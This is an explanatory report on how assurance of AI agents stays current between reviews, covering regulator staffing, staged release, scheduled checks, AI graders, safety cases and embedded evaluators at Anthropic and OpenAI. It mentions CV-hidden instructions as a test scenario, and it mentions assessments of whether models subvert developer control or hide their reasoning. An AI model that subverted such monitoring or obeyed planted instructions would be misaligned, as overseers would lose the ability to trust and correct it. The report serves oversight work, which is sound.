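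Australia is considering a more direct approach. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. One would require companies to report breaches within a set time, with some protection from penalties for those that report promptly. The government hasn't made clear how long companies will have. A deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the incident.

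### Who would carry out more reviews

More frequent review would need more people who know how to test agents, and public authorities already struggle to hire them. In late 2025, the EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff, close to its goal of 140. Gardhouse and colleagues say the number includes lawyers, economists and operations staff across six units, only two of which deal with the rules for agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models thought the goal was too low and proposed 100 people for the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the AI Act.

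METR has 30 staff working mostly on one subject, the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Comparing the AI Office with METR is a little unfair because the Office doesn't have to run every test itself, but it does have to judge other people's tests, which takes much the same knowledge.

Pay is one obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues compare annual base salaries for technical roles, mostly senior ones:

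| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000–422,000 |

The figures combine official pay scales with salary reports from websites such as Glassdoor, and the jobs aren't identical, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the first row and the others is large. An engineer could more than double the AI Office's top salary by moving to a company that the office supervises. Even at the UK institute, another public body, salaries start above the AI Office's maximum. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power to test large models, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

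National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Many EU countries are still deciding how large their authorities will be, and a recent German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts. If 50 of those staff did nothing but check test runs, for 1,600 hours a year each, they could complete 320 reviews the size of the recruitment agent's, enough to review 320 agents once a year or 80 agents every quarter. The real capacity would be much lower, because these authorities will also have to run test programmes for companies and a help desk.

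The EU avoids much of the bottleneck in outside review by letting most providers assess themselves, but these assessments are not independent. A rule that required frequent outside reviews would work only if there were enough reviewers to do them.

These staff numbers give little information about private auditors, who might do much of the work under a law like Illinois's. A public register such as California's would at least show how many there are. Experienced people seem to be scarce. METR, a 30-person organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic said in July that it was also talking to METR about an independent review of its own incidents.

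Outside experts can also add risks. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests resulted from a misunderstanding between two specialised companies, either of which could have checked the connection. Someone would have to examine the auditors' test environments as well as the agents inside them, which requires more of the same expertise. Australia will soon seek that expertise too, since its planned regulator is meant to evaluate AI models independently.

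## How assurance is kept current between reviews

A full review of the recruitment agent can go out of date within weeks, and repeating it more often is expensive, so providers need cheaper ways to check whether their evidence is still valid. There is little research on this. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concern behaviour and only 14 concern whether evidence stays valid over time.

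### Staged release

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version more freedom and more users step by step, and decides beforehand when to continue and when to go back. Here is an invented plan for the recruitment agent.

| Stage | Set-up | Move on after | Go back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | 2,995 prepared applications | No serious mistakes | One serious mistake |
| Simulation | Three simulated months of hiring | No double bookings or misdirected letters | Either of these |
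| Limited use | 100 real applications a day for 30 days | No serious mistakes | One serious mistake |
| Wider use | All 2,000 applications a day | Final stage | An unexplained shift in invitations |

In the simulation, software plays the applicants and managers, so bookings accumulate and the simulated people change their minds. During limited use, the applicants are real, but a recruiter reviews each run before any letter goes out. If the new version needs a conformity assessment, the assessment must come before limited use, unless the provider follows the EU AI Act's separate procedure for real-world tests.

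Limited use reduces harm mainly because people can still read every run. One recruiter can read 100 runs in about eight hours. If a fault causes a serious mistake in 1 in 100 applications, a recruiter who reads every run will find the first mistake after about a day, before the letter goes out. If the provider instead released the version to everyone and read a random 1% of runs, it would take about five days to find a mistake, and the agent would have made about 100 by then.

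However, the first users may not resemble later ones. A month of use at an inland warehouse reveals little about how an agent will perform at a port where half of the drivers hold foreign licences. Some faults are also unlikely to appear until volume is high. For example, applicants rarely compete for the same interview slot when there are 100 a day, but often do when there are 2,000.

The conditions for moving to the next stage matter as much as the stages. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose turning each entry in a register of an agent's risks into a test scenario. The tester measures how quickly the safeguards detect the problem, whether they contain it, and how much harm remains, then combines the results into a "Risk Coverage Score". A single score makes versions easy to compare, but good results on minor risks could hide a failure on the worst one, so the provider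 would do better to set a separate condition for each severe risk. The score also omits any risk missing from the register.

Returning an agent to closer human oversight also needs planning. A companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes an approach from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which agents start with mandatory human oversight, gain autonomy gradually, and lose some of it automatically after a security event. If the recruitment agent went back to drafting letters for approval while handling 2,000 applications a day, recruiters couldn't keep up, so the employer would have to decide in advance that letters wait, and for how long.

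### Reuse of evidence

A provider can use some evidence produced by others. If a cloud company has shown in tests that its platform's software blocks forbidden tool calls, the provider of any agent on that platform can rely on those tests.

The companion report suggests that such shared controls are becoming more common. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and the full consensus document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report sets out ten non-binding principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. Its examples come largely from what developers have published about their own practice, so they are better evidence of what companies say they do than of how well it works.

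Identity is an example of a reusable control. An agent needs credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. According to Casper and Mindermann, Google Cloud ties each agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so nobody can use stolen ones elsewhere. Google can test this once for all its customers, but each customer still has to decide what its own agent may do.

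The US government has reused security evidence for cloud services since 2011, under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An assessor examines a service against a common set of controls, and other agencies can use the results instead of starting again. Under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate. Each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own use, and remains responsible for its share of the controls, such as deciding which employees get accounts. After the first assessment, cloud companies have traditionally also had to submit monthly vulnerability scans and undergo a yearly assessment.

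FedRAMP is a good precedent for login systems, encryption and logs because these work in much the same way for every customer. Each provider has to test an agent's judgement for its own use, so FedRAMP is a poor precedent for that testing.

Suppose ten providers build high-risk agents on one platform. Testing the platform's controls takes an assumed 400 hours, and checking 2,995 runs takes each provider 250 hours. If each provider did all of this itself, the total would be 6,500 hours. Sharing the platform tests reduces it by 55%, to 2,900. But if each provider also follows the recruitment company's less labour-intensive plan for re-tests, checking runs takes each provider 1,550 hours in the first year. Sharing then reduces the total by only 18%, because nearly all the re-testing concerns behaviour, which each provider still has to check itself.

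Reused evidence also needs an expiry condition. The companion report recommends that model developers announce material changes, such as further training, and that the agent's credentials be reconfirmed after each announcement. A recruitment company could treat other reused evidence the same way, and stop relying on a platform test once the platform changes the tested software.

### Scheduled checks

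An agent can start failing even when nobody has decided to change it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that employees built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Once it was handling sensitive work, someone asked how anybody would notice if it stopped working correctly and who would receive the alert, and nobody knew.

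They propose a framework for continuous assurance, a recurring process that collects evidence about whether an agent is ready for use. It starts with a dependency map, which lists everything the agent needs to work, such as its model, tools, data sources, permissions and schedule. For the recruitment agent, the map would largely repeat the provider's inventory and add whatever depends on the agent's output.

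From the map, the organisation writes a "readiness contract", a list of minimum conditions that somebody can observe. The recruitment agent's might require that:

- the applicant database and job descriptions are reachable and up to date
- each of the 12 tools responds to a test call with the expected fields
- every assessment contains a score, a reason and an outcome
- ten sample applications produce acceptable results
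- a named person is responsible for the agent.

Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after a relevant change, such as a model update or a new permission. Each check produces a record of what failed, how strong the evidence is, how serious the failure is, and what to do about it. For an unimportant agent, the record may go to its owner. If a business relies on the agent every day, the record of a failure should go to an administrator, who may restrict the agent until it is ready again.

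The main benefit of more frequent checks is that they find faults sooner. If the connection to the licence register breaks, a daily check will find the fault after 12 hours on average, by which time the agent has handled about 1,000 applications. An hourly check will find it after about 42 applications. More frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If each of 30 checks gives a false alarm 0.5% of the time, running them daily produces about one false alarm a week, and running them hourly produces between three and four a day. Levy and Berger therefore recommend light checks for informal agents and stricter ones for legal, financial or customer-facing work.

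They say the framework finds operational failures but does not prove that an agent behaves correctly. An agent with working tools, complete records and a responsible owner can still reject qualified people who live far from the warehouse. The ten sample applications might reveal this, but ten clean results rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Repeating the same ten every day would add little beyond showing whether something had changed.

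Levy and Berger tested a prototype built on a language model in six scenarios. In four, the evidence showed a definite fault, such as a missing source document or an agent without an owner, and the prototype judged the agent not ready. In the other two, the prototype correctly reported that the evidence was insufficient. All six results matched what the researchers had written down beforehand. This shows that the method can work, but six successes would rule out only error rates above 39%, even if the scenarios had been a random sample. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves and didn't measure false alarms or how many real faults the prototype would find.

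The prototype's designers acknowledge another weakness. An auditor built on a language model can drift in the same ways as the agents it checks, because its model and tools can change. The designers suggest testing the auditor on a fixed set of cases with known answers and comparing its results with those of other agents. Without such tests, a month with no alerts could mean either that the agents are fine or that the auditor has stopped detecting problems.

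### Testing by AI

AI can also run the tests. The companion report describes Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses one agent to build realistic situations and play the other participants, and language models to score the records. People then read the most worrying cases. Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also used it.

To test the recruitment agent, a person would describe a risk, such as an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. The testing agent would then write many such CVs, answer the recruitment agent's chat questions and adapt when an attempt failed. This can produce test cases that nobody would have had time to write.

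The largest saving comes from having an AI grader read the runs first. If the grader costs as much per run as the agent and flags 5% of runs for a person to read, the cost of checking 2,995 runs falls from about $10,000 to about $1,800. For millions of records, AI review is the only realistic option. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 770,000 hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic had Claude review.

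It is harder to establish how far to trust the grader. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 is long outdated, and choosing the better of two answers is easier than finding one wrong step among 25.

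Agreement is also a misleading measure when failures are rare. If 3 of 3,000 runs contain a serious mistake, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99.9% of the time and finds none of the mistakes. The provider needs to know what share of failures the grader catches, which it can estimate using planted failures.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This is informed opinion rather than a measured error rate. The investigators had no obvious reason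 to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own investigation, though the article's publisher belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI.

Another objection is that the tester and the tested agent may share blind spots. If both misread 03/04 as 4 March, the tester will approve the incorrect booking. Suppose one grader misses 20 of 100 failures. A second grader with the same miss rate but unrelated weaknesses would miss only 4 of those 20. If the second grader uses the same model as the first and misses 16 of them, the provider has paid for a second grader that catches only 4 more failures.

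Planted failures may not reveal that a grader shares the agent's weaknesses, because a similar model may find the agent's own mistakes harder to detect. A grader from another developer should help, although models trained on similar text can have similar weaknesses. An ordinary program that compares dates doesn't have these weaknesses. The companion report describes a sensible order of preference from Anthropic, which is to use fixed rules where possible, a language model where necessary, and people where the result needs further validation.

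### Safety cases

Staged release, shared evidence, scheduled checks and AI testers can leave a provider with many results but no clear conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. It also states what has to be true for the evidence to count. The recruitment agent's might include these parts:

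| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications | 2,995 clean test runs | 1% of applications mention a foreign driving licence |
| The agent writes only to the right applicant | Tests of the email tool's restrictions | Addresses on file are correct |
| Screening catches most remaining mistakes | Planted failures | Real mistakes resemble the planted ones |

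Suppose a port employer starts using the agent, and monitoring shows that half of the applications the employer receives mention a foreign licence. The assumption behind the first claim is now false for this employer. If the agent mishandles 1 in 50 such applications, as in the earlier example, it will make a serious mistake in 1 in 100 applications overall, ten times the claimed limit.

The provider first limits the harm by having recruiters decide every application with a foreign licence. It then checks whether its other claims depend on the same assumption. The second claim doesn't, so the tests of the email tool remain valid. The third might if none of the planted failures involved a foreign licence. A test of 299 applications with foreign licences would almost certainly reveal the fault. The provider can then repair the agent and test the new configuration, or rewrite the claim so that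 it excludes these applications.

In this example, the warning comes from counting licences, which is much easier than noticing wrongful rejections. Writing down its assumptions lets the provider check them through monitoring before anyone has found a mistake, and avoid repeating tests that the change doesn't affect. A plan for changes approved in advance can form part of the same argument.

A safety case still depends on its writers' willingness to find problems. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for many years. An AI provider could make the same mistake by treating a year without complaints as evidence that its agent treats applicants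 fairly.

The same kind of argument can apply to a model before release. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that new outside assessments of models in training and internal use complement its own safety cases. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

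These claims depend on one another. If Apollo finds that a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use becomes weaker evidence, because OpenAI might have missed attempts. A list of four passed tests would not show this dependence.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

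Embedded evaluators could solve some of the problems with reviews held at fixed points. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release, and speak directly to staff. They could therefore notice a failed assumption months before a finished report reached anyone outside the company.

The companies have so far set up very different arrangements. Anthropic announced its partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, then gave six METR employees access on 15 October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November.

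| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert control | Four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
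| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Only that run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. METR has not yet tested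 these terms with a finding that Anthropic would rather not publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says employees help an outsider find blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

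According to Zvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters for keeping assurance current because an assessor who spends six weeks on an agreed topic is in effect doing a periodic review on site, and may never see a decision made in the seventh week. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first assessment with another in early 2027, though, lasting about eight weeks.

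Limits on access do less damage when evaluators can describe them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, but not what it was.

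Wide access can also make evaluators more dependent on the company. They work in its offices, on its equipment, and under its confidentiality rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI choose who does the assessments. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't choose another one.

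Funding creates a similar problem because Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which could relieve the shortage of people who know how to test agents. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

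An outsider with no access can check little beyond what the company publishes, so some dependence on the company is probably worth accepting while the arrangements are new. The evaluators' right to publish without a company veto matters most, because it lets other people judge whether they were too lenient. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger in this respect than the narrower assessments at OpenAI, and Accenture's commercial ties would be easier to accept if Accenture had the same right.

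None of these evaluators will examine the recruitment agent. The six people at Anthropic are equivalent to a fifth of METR's staff of 30, so the arrangement can't cover thousands of companies that build agents. The recruitment company can still use the published findings as evidence in its own safety case, for example about whether the underlying model hides what it has done. It would have to check that the findings cover the model version it uses, and still test whether its agent rejects people who can drive a forklift.
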